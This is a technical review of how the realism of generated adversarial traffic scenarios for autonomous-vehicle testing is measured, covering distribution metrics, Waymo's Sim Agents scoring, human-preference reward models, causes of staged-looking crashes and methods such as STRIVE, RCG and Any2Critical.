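Maximum mean discrepancy, which Feng and colleagues used to test where TrafficGen places vehicles, compares all the generated vehicles with all the recorded ones. It requires a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for two identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For recorded values x and generated values y, it is the square root of

mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

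The first two terms measure how similar the values are within each group, and the last how similar they are across the groups.

Suppose the recordings show one car standing at a traffic light and another passing at 15 metres per second, while a generator produces cars at 7 and 8 metres per second. Both pairs average 7.5, so comparing averages would not show the difference. With a Gaussian kernel 5 metres per second wide, the mean kernel value is 0.51 within the recorded pair, 0.99 within the generated pair and 0.33 between the two pairs. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives a squared maximum mean discrepancy of 0.84. With a kernel ten times as wide, it drops to 0.0004, so results computed with different kernels are not comparable.

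Feng and colleagues compared each attribute separately, so their test also can't detect when a generator swaps the speeds of a turning car and one going straight.

The realism deviation in CTG's results is based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one group of values into another. If the groups are the same size, the distance can be found by sorting both and averaging the differences. Accelerations of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 2, 2 differ by 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is 0.5.

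Sorting discards the order of events. The following two drives have the same accelerations in a different order:

| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in each second (m/s²) | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 2 |
| Acceleration, sorted | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Jerk from one second to the next (m/s³) | 0, 2, 0 | 2, −2, 2 |
| Jerk, sorted | 0, 0, 2 | −2, 2, 2 |

The Wasserstein distance between the drivers' accelerations is zero, even though driver B repeatedly presses and releases the accelerator. The distance between their jerk values is 1.33, so including jerk reveals the difference. This is presumably why the realism deviation averages the distances for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk.

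Jerk doesn't help detect a car that turns smoothly across traffic for no reason. At 8 metres per second, a car whose heading changes by 0.2 radians per second has a sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, whether it is entering an empty side street or crossing the path of a bus. The histograms for a smooth turn made for no reason look like those for any careful left turn, because none of the three quantities depends on the map or on other vehicles.

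Montali and colleagues also found that distances computed over a whole dataset were not very sensitive. An adversary in a scene with 20 vehicles accounts for only 5% of the values. If each of its accelerations were wrong by 3 metres per second squared, the distance for the scene would rise by at most 0.15. A tester can avoid this by computing the distance for adversaries alone, preferably comparing them with recorded near misses, since ordinary driving contains little hard braking.

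### Counting collisions and road departures

Real drivers seldom crash, so many researchers also report the share of vehicles that collide or leave the road. A high rate in ordinary traffic is a clear warning. A low one shows much less, as the experiments in Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, illustrate. One of their driving programs learned by imitating the whole Waymo training set. Another saw no human driving at all and learned by self-play, meaning that it practised among copies of itself. When each program drove all the road users in a scene, the rates were as follows:

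| Program | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.1% | 53.5% |
| Self-play | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Cornelisse and colleagues show the self-play program driving aggressively through narrow gaps, where a version anchored to a small amount of human driving data waits for the other vehicles to pass. The self-play program still looks far more realistic by these rates.

Collision rates also don't show who caused the crash. When the imitation program drove one car among replayed vehicles, it collided in 4.4% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.6%. In many of the other collisions, a replayed vehicle probably drove into it.

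Montali and colleagues point out that a generator can even reach a collision rate of zero by leaving every vehicle parked. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in a traffic model that lets the user adjust how each vehicle drives. The model was evaluated with a score that rises as vehicles drive more slowly, and an early version got a very high score by bringing 76% of the adjusted vehicles almost to a standstill. Lu and colleagues now report the share of stalled vehicles and the average speed alongside the score.

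A generator's off-road rate needs to be compared with the rate in the recorded data. Lu and colleagues measured a rate of about 17% in the Waymo recordings by the end of an eight-second scenario, perhaps because the dataset includes pedestrians. On this measure, a generator with a rate of zero would be further from the recordings than one with a rate of 17%.

### How Waymo's challenge combines the measures

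The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge combines several measures into a single score between 0 and 1. Entrants receive about one second of recorded movement and submit 32 simulations of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users. Waymo withholds the real outcome. For each road user and each measure, it makes a histogram from the 32 simulations and finds the probability of the real outcome under that histogram.

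The 2023 version of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge had nine measures of realism. Four describe movement: speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. Three describe interaction: collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road. In 2025 Waymo added a measure of whether vehicles run red lights.

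If p₁ … p_T are the probabilities of the real values at each time step, the score for a measure such as acceleration is

m = exp( (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T )

Suppose the recorded car's accelerations were 0, 0, 2, 2 and a simulator reproduced them perfectly in all 32 versions. Half the histogram is at 0 and half at 2, so every recorded value has a probability of 0.5, and m is 0.5. A simulator that produced 0, 2, 0, 2 would also get 0.5. Montali and colleagues pooled the time steps this way so that a simulated car doesn't lose points for braking a second later than the real one. As a result, even a perfect copy scores less than 1. The composite also has no measure of jerk, so the two drives' scores would differ only because of small differences in speed.

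Waymo probably still pools the steps into one histogram, because a copy of the recording still scores only 0.56 on the movement measures in the 2025 version. Its *Sim Agents* page now describes a separate histogram at each step, which would be stricter.

The overall score is a weighted average of the measures. In 2023, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other measure. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) justifies the double weight by arguing that human drivers almost never do either, so both clearly indicate unrealistic driving. This is doubtful for road departures, since the recordings have a 17% off-road rate. The weights have since changed, and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a weight of 0.05 for speed in the 2025 version. The published 2025 scores are consistent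 with weights of 20% for movement, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map, so smooth and natural motion counts for relatively little.

A model scores higher when its 32 futures differ, because they are then more likely to include the real one. Montali and colleagues found that a model producing varied futures scored 11% higher than the same model producing 32 copies of one future. Meaningless variety can also raise the score. In 2023, a program that kept every road user at its last speed and heading scored 0.287, and the same program with random noise added scored 0.324.

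The composite score is unsuitable for judging an adversarial scenario as a whole. If a recorded vehicle did not crash but two of its 32 simulated versions do, its collision score is about 0.93. If all 32 crash, which is the goal of the attack, its collision score is almost zero, however natural the driving was before the impact. The composite is more useful for choosing a traffic model before adding the attack.

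### Where the leading entries stand

The last formal round ran from 31 March to 22 May 2025, according to Waymo (2025). Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal round for 2026 but keeps the leaderboards open. In July 2026 Lu and colleagues listed these results, among others, on the 2025 version of the measures:

| Entry | Movement | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
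| Lu and colleagues' model | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.720 |
| TrajTok | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.786 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

SMART-R1 and TrajTok, the leading entries in this list, differ by only 0.0003 before rounding, too little to prefer one over the other. Both score within 0.05 of a copy of the recording. Neither lets a tester request a particular manoeuvre. The two models in the table that allow this score about 0.07 lower, and Lu and colleagues improved their result by generating 128 candidates and selecting the best.

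Scores from different years aren't comparable, because Waymo has changed the measures. In 2023, the best entry scored 0.645 and a copy of the recording scored 0.722. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a simulator whose vehicles follow hand-written rules.

Errors in the recordings also affect the ranking. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) examines a scene in which noise makes the recorded car appear to hit the road boundary. A model trained by reinforcement learning avoided the boundary in every version of the scene, yet scored much lower than a model without that training. A manual review found similar cases in about 6% of scenarios, a large share given that the leading entries differ only in the fourth decimal place.

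TrafficGen and other generators that place new vehicles need a different comparison, because a generated car has no recorded counterpart. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* challenge therefore uses one histogram for all the road users in a scene. This allows a model to put a car where the recording had none, but makes it harder to tell which vehicle behaved oddly.

### Asking people which traffic looks real

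In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues asked people whether they found the driving believable, which none of these statistics measures. They then used the answers to improve CTG.

Cao and colleagues used CTG with its no-collision rule to generate five versions of each of 500 nuScenes scenes. People watched videos of the five versions and picked the most realistic, or said that none looked realistic. These raters needed driving experience but no special expertise. Each pick produced four pairs, with the chosen version preferred to each of the others. When a rater rejected all five, the researchers counted the original recording as the preferred version.

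A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict these preferences. It gives each version S a number r(S), and its training loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the preferred version scores 1 point higher, σ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would choose it 73% of the time. Training raises the predicted probability of the version people chose, whether or not the model already scored it higher. Cao and colleagues then trained CTG further, adding the reward to its original training objective. The table gives the results on 100 other nuScenes scenes, and lower is better for every number.

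| Rule | Realism deviation before | Realism deviation after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.359 | 0.361 | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Target speed | 0.855 | 0.732 | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| No collision | 0.569 | 0.376 | 27.1% | 5.4% |
| No off-road driving | 0.501 | 0.392 | 45.5% | 21.4% |
| Goal waypoint | 0.564 | 0.734 | 38.7% | 34.1% |

The failure rate fell under every rule, including by 80% under the no-collision rule. The realism deviation fell clearly under three rules but rose under the waypoint rule, so learning from human preferences didn't always bring the statistics closer to real driving. Cao and colleagues suggest that guidance towards a goal may outweigh what the model learned from the reward.

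The size of the improvement is uncertain. CTG's figures before the extra training are identical to those Zhong and colleagues published for 20-second simulations, but Cao and colleagues state that their own simulations lasted 10 seconds. If they ran only the retrained model for 10 seconds, some of the fall in failures would come from vehicles having less time to crash. They also didn't test CTG after the same amount of extra training without the reward, which would have shown how much the human choices contributed.

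The same reward model, trained on people's choices among CTG's videos, also lowered the failure rates of two other traffic models, from 31.4% to 23% for BITS and from 39% to 22% for TrafficGen. This suggests that people's preferences reflect faults the models share, such as driving off the road. Cao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether people also judged videos from BITS and TrafficGen.

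The study by Cao and colleagues provides little evidence of what people find realistic. They don't report how many people took part, how often two people chose the same version or how often someone rejected all five. They also didn't ask people to judge the retrained models. Instead, they measured human preference after training with the reward model's score, which the training was designed to improve. They claim that STRIVE, CTG and TrafficGen often fail to match human perceptions of realism, but they present no ratings of STRIVE's scenarios.

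The reward model would also be unreliable for scoring adversarial scenarios. It was trained on traffic meant to avoid collisions, and the drop in failures suggests that it strongly penalises crashes. A tester using it on these scenarios would have to stop each one shortly before impact and check the model's scores against new human judgements.

A tester can collect such judgements in a small study by showing people equal numbers of generated scenarios and recorded near misses and asking which are real. The videos could all be drawn in the same style and cut off before any contact. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and for one person judging 100 videos, a score between about 40% and 60% would be consistent with guessing. At least two people should judge every video, because if they often disagree, no statistic can match both sets of judgements.

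## Why generated scenarios look unrealistic to people

A generated crash can look staged even when its accelerations are ordinary and the crash was avoidable. This has at least five likely causes. Experiments show that three of them affect how the simulated vehicles move: the lack of crashes in the training data, surrounding traffic that doesn't react, and simplified motion. The other two, an adversary aimed at the ego vehicle's future path and keeping the worst of many samples, follow from how the methods work, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of these experiments included human judgments of realism, so it is an inference that unusual movement makes the scenarios look unrealistic to people.

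### Collisions lie outside the training data

Because its training data contains no crashes, STRIVE relaxes the penalty on improbable driving for the likely adversary.

Rempe and colleagues tested this concession by running two versions of the search against the rule-based planner. Both omit the term that keeps vehicles near their recorded movements, and they differ only in whether the likely adversary gets the reduced penalty.

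| Measure | Reduced penalty for the adversary | Same penalty for every vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 34.6% | 30.5% |
| Improbability of the adversary (negative log-likelihood) | 611.6 | 110.4 |
| Adversary's acceleration (m/s²) | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| Adversaries that touched non-drivable ground | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Solvable collisions | 80.1% | 76.1% |

The concession makes the adversary far less probable and adds few collisions. Over 496 scenes, the rates correspond to about 172 collisions with the concession and 151 without it, of which about 138 and 115 were solvable. Without the concession, a tester would lose about one in six of the solvable scenarios.

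The fall in the solvable share is not reliable, because each column covers only the scenes in which that version caused a collision. Rempe and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable. In the 33 scenes where every version of the search succeeded, the number of solvable scenes rose from 26 (78.8%) to 28 (84.8%). The adversary's improbability fell in these scenes too, from 579.2 to 89.2.

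The improbability scores probably exaggerate how odd the adversary looks. Under STRIVE's full objective, the other vehicles stay fairly close to their recorded movements but score 365.2 on average, so by this measure they are less typical than an adversary that scores 110.4. The acceleration hardly differs between the two versions. The experiment shows that the penalty controls how far the adversary departs from the traffic model, but a viewer might not notice all of that departure.

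Rempe and colleagues say that their measures are imperfect and that it may be impossible to tell which version is better, because that depends on what the scenarios are for. They say the collisions generated with the full penalty arise in more typical traffic. A tester who wants believable drivers could start with the full penalty and reduce it only in scenes where the search fails.

A more basic remedy is to train on crash data, though such data is scarce. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025) introduced CRAG, a model that separates normal from risky behaviour in its latent space to make better use of limited crash data.

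### The adversary aims at the ego vehicle

STRIVE's adversarial loss pulls the adversary towards the ego vehicle's predicted path, but doesn't account for where the adversary's driver wants to go or for damage to their car. The search can therefore produce a car that leaves its route and enters the ego vehicle's path just in time to be hit.

Suppose the adversary is on a side road, 40 metres from the ego vehicle's lane and travelling at 10 metres per second. It would cross safely about a second before the ego vehicle arrives. Braking steadily at 0.8 metres per second squared delays it by a second, which causes a collision. This braking is gentle enough to pass any check on acceleration, but a viewer sees a driver slow down on an empty road for no reason and then pull out in front of a car.

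*Any2Critical* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) forbids its generator from producing "omniscient preemption", meaning an action that relies solely on information about the future. It also forbids forced collisions with vehicles on unrelated paths.

Drivers in real crashes seem to behave quite differently from optimised adversaries, which respond with great precision. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied surveillance videos of 144 crashes involving 385 road users and labelled each person's manoeuvres by whether they made the situation safer or more dangerous. Of the 117 unsafe manoeuvres, 83 were failures to respond, 20 were swerves and 14 were braking. The team left out unavoidable collisions and preferred scenes with subtle or reactive behaviour, so the proportions may differ in crashes generally.

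The adversary's path depends on the ego vehicle's future path because the objective includes it. We can only infer how much this dependence makes the scenarios look staged, but an experiment could measure it by comparing the same attack with and without access to the future path.

One remedy is to give the adversary a destination, as Safe-Sim does by penalising departures from a planned route. A tester could also imitate inattention by letting an ordinary driver model control the other car and switching off its response to the ego vehicle for a second or two. Fewer runs would end in a collision, but the driver's inattention would explain those that did.

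### Bystanders do not react

In many tests, the vehicles around the ego vehicle and the adversary follow fixed paths. In STRIVE, these vehicles can respond during the search, but the finished scenario stores their movements. If a developer changes the planner and reruns the scenario, the surrounding vehicles repeat the stored movements, as in log replay.

People in real crashes usually try to prevent them. Stoler and colleagues studied 385 road users and counted 142 cases of braking and 86 of swerving that reduced the danger.

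There is good evidence that unresponsive traffic causes artificial collisions. STRIVE tested its rule-based planner with 432 combinations of settings in unmodified scenes from nuScenes, which contains no crashes. Even with the best combination for each scene, the planner collided in 3.2% of scenes. STRIVE attributes these collisions to replayed traffic that doesn't react and to ego vehicles that start outside the lanes the planner can follow. TrafficGen shows the effect more directly, since its vehicles collided less often when the network updated their paths every second.

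One remedy is to let a traffic model drive the bystanders during the test, and the adversary can react as well. Stoler and colleagues compared two earlier attack methods, CAT and SEAL. CAT's adversary plays back a chosen trajectory, while SEAL's treats the trajectory as a goal and adjusts on the way. SEAL's accelerations were closer to recorded ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.160 compared with 0.291 for CAT. The two methods also choose their trajectories differently, so reaction may not explain the whole difference.

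### Simplified motion and half-second steps

Vehicle models make individual cars move more realistically, but they also introduce errors. When Rempe and colleagues removed the bicycle model from STRIVE's traffic model and let the network output positions directly, the share of trajectories that left the drivable area fell from 10.6% to 7.2%, and the share of vehicles that overlapped another fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

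Generated scenarios probably look unrealistic because small errors in acceleration build up. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts a car 1.8 metres out of position after six seconds, which is enough to put it over a kerb or into the next lane.

The half-second steps in nuScenes cause other problems. A car that turns through an ordinary junction at half a radian per second changes its heading by 14 degrees between positions, so a video that joins the positions with straight lines shows the car turning in jerks. Coarse annotations also affect what the model learns, because STRIVE calculates speeds from the differences between successive positions. If three successive positions are each wrong by 10 centimetres, in alternating directions, the acceleration calculated from them is wrong by 1.6 metres per second squared, which is more than the average acceleration of STRIVE's adversaries.

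Recording a scene only every half second can even hide the collision. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real* (2025), examined DeepScenario, a public collection of simulated driving that stores six moments from each three-second scene. In 122 of its 1,050 collision scenarios, the ego vehicle doesn't touch another vehicle in any stored moment. The contact happened between two stored moments or after the last one, so a viewer would not see it.

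Some faults come from the simulator itself. DeepScenario's first author told Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi that the simulator could throw a car into the air after a collision, and that it changed the weather instantly.

These causes are easier to fix than the others. A tester can interpolate the paths smoothly before showing them and stop the video at the moment of contact. Running the finished scenario in a simulator that models tyres would reveal any path that a real car couldn't follow.

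### Keeping the worst of many samples

Several generators produce many candidate movements and keep the most dangerous one. LD-Scene, for example, keeps the best attack out of ten. If a traffic model occasionally produces a mistaken movement, this procedure is likely to select it.

Suppose a model generates 1,000 trajectories, and 10 contain an error, such as a sharp turn for no reason. Five of those 10 hit the ego vehicle, as do 5 of the other 990. Trajectories with errors then make up 1% of the samples but 50% of the collisions. A tester who looks only at the collisions would conclude that the model is very poor, although 99% of its trajectories contain no error.

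No experiment described here counts how many selected scenarios contain such errors, so this cause is inferred. The closest evidence comes from SaFeR. When its adversary could choose from 50 candidate movements instead of 20, it caused only a few more collisions but drove at much less realistic speeds. Stoler and colleagues also argue that CAT and SEAL often produce unrealistic adversaries because they focus too much on getting close to the ego vehicle or forcing it off its path.

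A tester can avoid unrealistic scenarios by discarding improbable candidates before choosing the most dangerous one. The tester can also rerun a collision scenario with slightly different adversary paths. If the collision happens only with one exact path, the cause may be an error in the traffic model.

### How simulated collisions differ from reported ones

Removing these causes would make individual vehicles move more naturally, but a set of crashes can still be unrealistic as a whole. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared DeepScenario's collisions with real ones that companies testing autonomous vehicles had reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

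Of 603 reports, 67 were excluded because they were hard to read and 254 because a person was driving, which left 282. DeepScenario supplied 1,049 collisions, which its developers had searched for on a simulated map of San Francisco using an open driving system called Apollo. The comparison covered five attributes that both sources recorded: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

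| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Side impact | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Head-on | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, on a lit street | 32.6% | 49.6% |

Some of the differences between the two sets come from the settings, because DeepScenario used rain and clear weather about equally. Others may come from how the companies tested. The reports don't include how often the companies drove in rain, and if they seldom did, few of their crashes would have happened in rain.

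Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared individual scenarios by writing each one as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each option that applied, and measuring the distances between the lists. DeepScenario contained 24 combinations of attributes, and 17 of them exactly matched one of the 40 combinations in the California reports. They concluded that the simulated collisions were similar to real ones, even though the proportions differed.

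This match is weak evidence of realism. DeepScenario used two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, its collisions fell into six types, and all 24 possible combinations occurred. The match therefore shows mainly that common crash types also happen in common conditions. The comparison leaves out how the vehicles moved, where most of the five causes would show. A rear-end collision in clear daylight counts as a perfect match whether the driver behind was distracted or sped up on purpose.

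The California reports describe each vehicle's movement before the crash using 18 options, such as changing lanes or reversing. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi couldn't use this information because DeepScenario lacked an equivalent. They recommend that future collections record manoeuvres and relative positions, which would allow a more informative comparison.

### Choosing attacks that resemble real crashes: RCG

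Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG) takes movement into account. It changes a generator's selection of candidate attacks to favour those that resemble real drivers' dangerous behaviour.

Stoler and colleagues first trained a neural network to turn each road user's trajectory, together with those of nearby road users, into a short vector. They used Waymo recordings and labelled the behaviour in them automatically. For each road user, they calculated

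d = risk of the actual movement − risk of carrying on passively

where carrying on passively means staying in the lane at a constant speed. A clearly positive d counts as unsafe, a clearly negative one as safe, and anything in between as neutral. Training pulled the vectors of behaviour with the same label together and pushed the others apart. The team then adjusted the network using the 385 trajectories from crash videos, which they had labelled by hand.

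To attack an ego vehicle, RCG takes these steps:

1. A motion forecasting model proposes 32 trajectories for the adversary.
2. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the paths the ego vehicle took in earlier runs.
3. It converts each of the six into a vector and measures the distance to the most similar unsafe examples.
4. It selects the trajectory with the smallest average distance.

Stoler and colleagues replaced the selection rules in CAT and SEAL with this procedure. The table gives averages over all the driving agents they tested. A lower success rate for the ego vehicle means a more effective attack.

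| Method | Ego vehicle succeeded | Distance from recorded accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 |

RCG made the attacks less effective and the accelerations more realistic, though only slightly so for CAT. The distance for heading hardly changed. Because RCG replaced only the selection rule, the results show that how a generator chooses among candidates affects realism.

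The examples show the difference more clearly than the averages. In one scene, SEAL's adversary merged directly into the ego vehicle, while RCG's cut in and narrowly missed it. In another, SEAL's adversary drove across the lane towards the edge of the road, and the ego vehicle hit its side. With RCG, both cars turned into the same lane and touched lightly. But the team chose these examples and didn't ask independent viewers to compare the two methods.

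The learned vectors also separate safe from unsafe behaviour only weakly. A simple classifier that used them to predict the three labels was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% when the network had neither the contrastive training nor the crash videos. The network doesn't receive a map, because the videos came without reliable ones, so it can't distinguish a turn that crosses a lane marking from one that follows it.

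Training results give some evidence that the more subtle attacks are useful. Adding RCG raised the average success rate of driving agents in test scenarios from 36.8% to 40.4% when they were trained against CAT, and from 39.8% to 42.8% when they were trained against SEAL. The advertised improvement of 9.2% is relative, and the absolute gain is about 3 percentage points. CAT's more aggressive attacks hardly helped without RCG, since agents trained without any adversary reached 36.1%.

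### Building scenes from crash reports: Any2Critical and others

Police and government crash reports record how a collision came about, which can't be learned from a trajectory or a distance. Any2Critical uses these reports to decide what should go wrong in a given scene.

The method starts with a photograph or video frame of everyday traffic. Image-recognition models find the lanes and vehicles, and a language model uses them to set up a similar scene in the MetaDrive simulator. The method then searches a database of more than 5,000 crash reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Huang and colleagues had converted each report into five fields: the road layout, the type of collision, the maximum speed, the relative positions of the vehicles, and the sequence of actions that led to the crash.

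Any2Critical scores each report by how well its layout, speed and positions match the scene. It groups the good matches by collision type and takes the three closest reports from each of the three most common types. The language model uses these reports to choose the vehicles' positions, speeds and actions. Any2Critical then checks the result against rules that enforce traffic law and physical limits and forbid acting on knowledge of the future. If the simulation ends without a crash, the language model revises the actions and tries again.

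This deals with the adversary's lack of a motive more directly than any penalty on acceleration, because a driver who turns left without noticing an oncoming car has a reason for being in the way. But the reports don't give second-by-second paths, so the language model has to generate them. Repeating the attempt until there is a crash also brings back the selection problem, unless the rules catch every odd result. Because the method keeps only the three most frequent collision types, it may leave out the rare ones that Huang and colleagues want to preserve.

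They report an average collision rate of 89.69% across several driving systems. This shows that the crashes are effective, not that they look real.

Language models may also ignore the report they are given. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, observe that a model's general knowledge can override the details, so that it draws a typical junction instead of the one in the report. They correct this by computing the probability of each next word twice, with and without the report, and favouring words that the report makes more likely:

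new probability ∝ p(with report) · ( p(with report) / p(without report) )^α

Suppose the model generates the number of lanes. With the report, it gives "two" and "three" a probability of 50% each. Without the report, it gives them 20% and 80%. With α = 1, the corrected probabilities are 80% for "two" and 20% for "three". The model generates both the road and the vehicles' behaviour this way, so they should fit together.

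Zhao and colleagues classified 88.1% of their scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for the baseline. This percentage, like Any2Critical's collision rate, measures how dangerous the scenarios are. *CrashAgent* (2025) also uses the sketches that accompany crash reports. One language-model agent interprets the sketch, another builds the road and a third writes the vehicles' behaviour.

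### When an implausible scenario is still worth running

Real crashes often look strange too. In one of the videos that Stoler and colleagues studied, a cyclist rides into a collision without reacting, while an approaching car brakes to soften the impact. In another, a car cuts in, a second swerves to avoid it, and a third has to brake and swerve to avoid the second. The team did not penalise adversaries for leaving the road, because vehicles in real crashes often do. Requiring generated scenarios to look like ordinary traffic would exclude many of these events, so it is fairer to compare them with recorded crashes and near misses.

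Rarity isn't a good reason to reject a scenario either. DeepScenario contains collisions with pedestrians in the rain, and such crashes can happen even though the 282 California reports contain none. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi treat these cases as a reason to use simulation alongside road tests. They note that European approval rules require manufacturers to test reasonably foreseeable situations as well as those already observed.

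An unrealistic crash can still expose a real defect. Rempe and colleagues found STRIVE's rear-end collisions unrealistic and left them out when they adjusted their planner. In most of the rear-end and head-on scenarios, the planner crashed with every setting they tried, because it couldn't change lanes. Cars on real roads also need to change lanes in much more ordinary situations, such as passing a broken-down van.

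This argument holds only if the defect doesn't depend on the implausible part of the scenario. A tester can check this by keeping the danger and replacing its cause. If an adversary crosses the centre line to hit the ego vehicle, the tester could replace it with a driver who moves out to pass a parked lorry. If the planner still fails, the defect is worth correcting. If the planner fails only when the other car follows its every evasive move, the developer has learned little about how the planner would handle real traffic.

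## Using the scenarios to improve and judge a driving system

A developer can use a few hundred generated crashes to find faults in a driving system, adjust its settings or train it. These crashes alone don't show how often the system would crash on the road. To estimate that, the developer also has to know how much more often each dangerous movement occurs in the simulation than in real traffic.

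### Sorting crashes to find a fault

Crashes of the same kind often have the same cause, so it helps to group them before looking for explanations. Rempe and colleagues grouped STRIVE's crashes by two properties at the moment of impact, both measured relative to the ego vehicle: the direction in which the adversary lies and the direction in which it is heading. These two angles are enough to separate the common types, as in these illustrative cases:

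| Type of crash | Position of the adversary | Heading of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Ahead | Opposite to the ego vehicle's |
| Ego vehicle hits a car that cut in | Ahead | Nearly the same |
| Adversary hits the ego vehicle from behind | Behind | Nearly the same |
| Adversary hits the right side | To the right | Across the ego vehicle's path |

The grouping method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each crash to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its crashes, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Rempe and colleagues used ten groups and looked at examples before naming them.

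Next, the developer reruns each group of scenarios with many different planner settings. If some settings avoid the crash, the developer can tune the planner. If every setting fails, the planner probably lacks an ability it needs, just as the rule-based planner could not change lanes.

The size of a group does not reliably indicate its importance, because it also depends on which crashes the search can produce easily. The developer should first remove the crashes that have no solution, which were most common among the rear-end crashes.

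### Tuning without making ordinary driving worse

Rempe and colleagues then used the generated crashes to choose the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed and how it calculates the probability of a collision. They tried every combination on a grid and kept the one with the fewest collisions. The table gives the results on scenes set aside for testing.

| Tuning | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, generated scenes | Impact speed, generated scenes |
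|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Ordinary and generated scenes together | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Separate accident mode, learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |
| Separate accident mode, perfect switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.4 m/s |

Tuning the planner on both kinds of scene prevented a quarter of the collisions in the generated scenes but caused more in ordinary ones. The collision rate fell by 17.2 percentage points in the generated scenes and rose by 1.4 in the ordinary ones, so tuning reduces collisions overall only if more than about 7.5% of the scenes the planner encounters are as hard as the generated ones. The share in real traffic is surely far smaller.

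The remaining crashes were also faster. A collision at 13.9 metres per second involves about 75% more energy than one at 10.5, so fewer crashes may not mean less harm.

Rempe and colleagues attributed the problem to using one group of settings for all situations, which made the planner too aggressive in ordinary traffic. They added a second group, the accident mode, and tuned it only on generated crashes. A small classifier uses the last two seconds of traffic to select the mode. This kept most of the benefit without increasing the collision rate in ordinary scenes.

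The perfect switch, which changes mode two seconds before the known collision, did no better than the learned one, so better detection of danger would not have helped this planner much. The planner was limited by its inability to leave its lane.

These results probably come from a small test. The smallest test set consistent with all three percentages for the generated scenes has 35 scenarios, with 24, 18 and 19 crashes. If the set was that size, the accident mode and the combined tuning differed by one crash. The classifier was also trained on STRIVE's scenarios, so it may be better at detecting STRIVE's adversaries than danger in general.

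### Training on generated traffic: TrafficGen

Reinforcement learning can use generated traffic even if the traffic wasn't designed to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues trained driving agents on four sets of 1,000 scenarios each: recorded Waymo traffic, traffic from TrafficGen, denser traffic from TrafficGen, and artificial roads with traffic placed by hand-written rules. They trained five agents on each set, each with a different random seed, and tested them all on the same 100 recorded scenarios. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five agents.

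| Training set | Reached the destination | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 60% ± 11 | 3.65 ± 0.71 |
| Hand-written rules | 31% ± 4 | 2.82 ± 0.71 |
| TrafficGen | 62% ± 6 | 3.01 ± 0.26 |
| TrafficGen with more vehicles | 61% ± 4 | 2.14 ± 0.32 |

Generated traffic was about as good as recorded traffic for teaching an agent to reach its destination. This is useful to a developer who has a map but few recordings from the area. Training on artificial roads worked much worse, though either the roads or the traffic could be the cause.

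In their appendix, Feng and colleagues define the safety cost as one point for every time step in which the vehicle touches another vehicle, an obstacle or the pavement, though elsewhere they describe it as the average number of collisions. A collision doesn't end the run, so a car that scrapes along a kerb for three time steps scores as badly as one that has three separate crashes lasting one step each.

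A low cost can also mean that the agent failed early. A run ends when the vehicle leaves the drivable area, so it accumulates no further cost. This may be why the agents trained on artificial roads have a lower cost than those trained on recorded traffic, despite reaching their destination only half as often.

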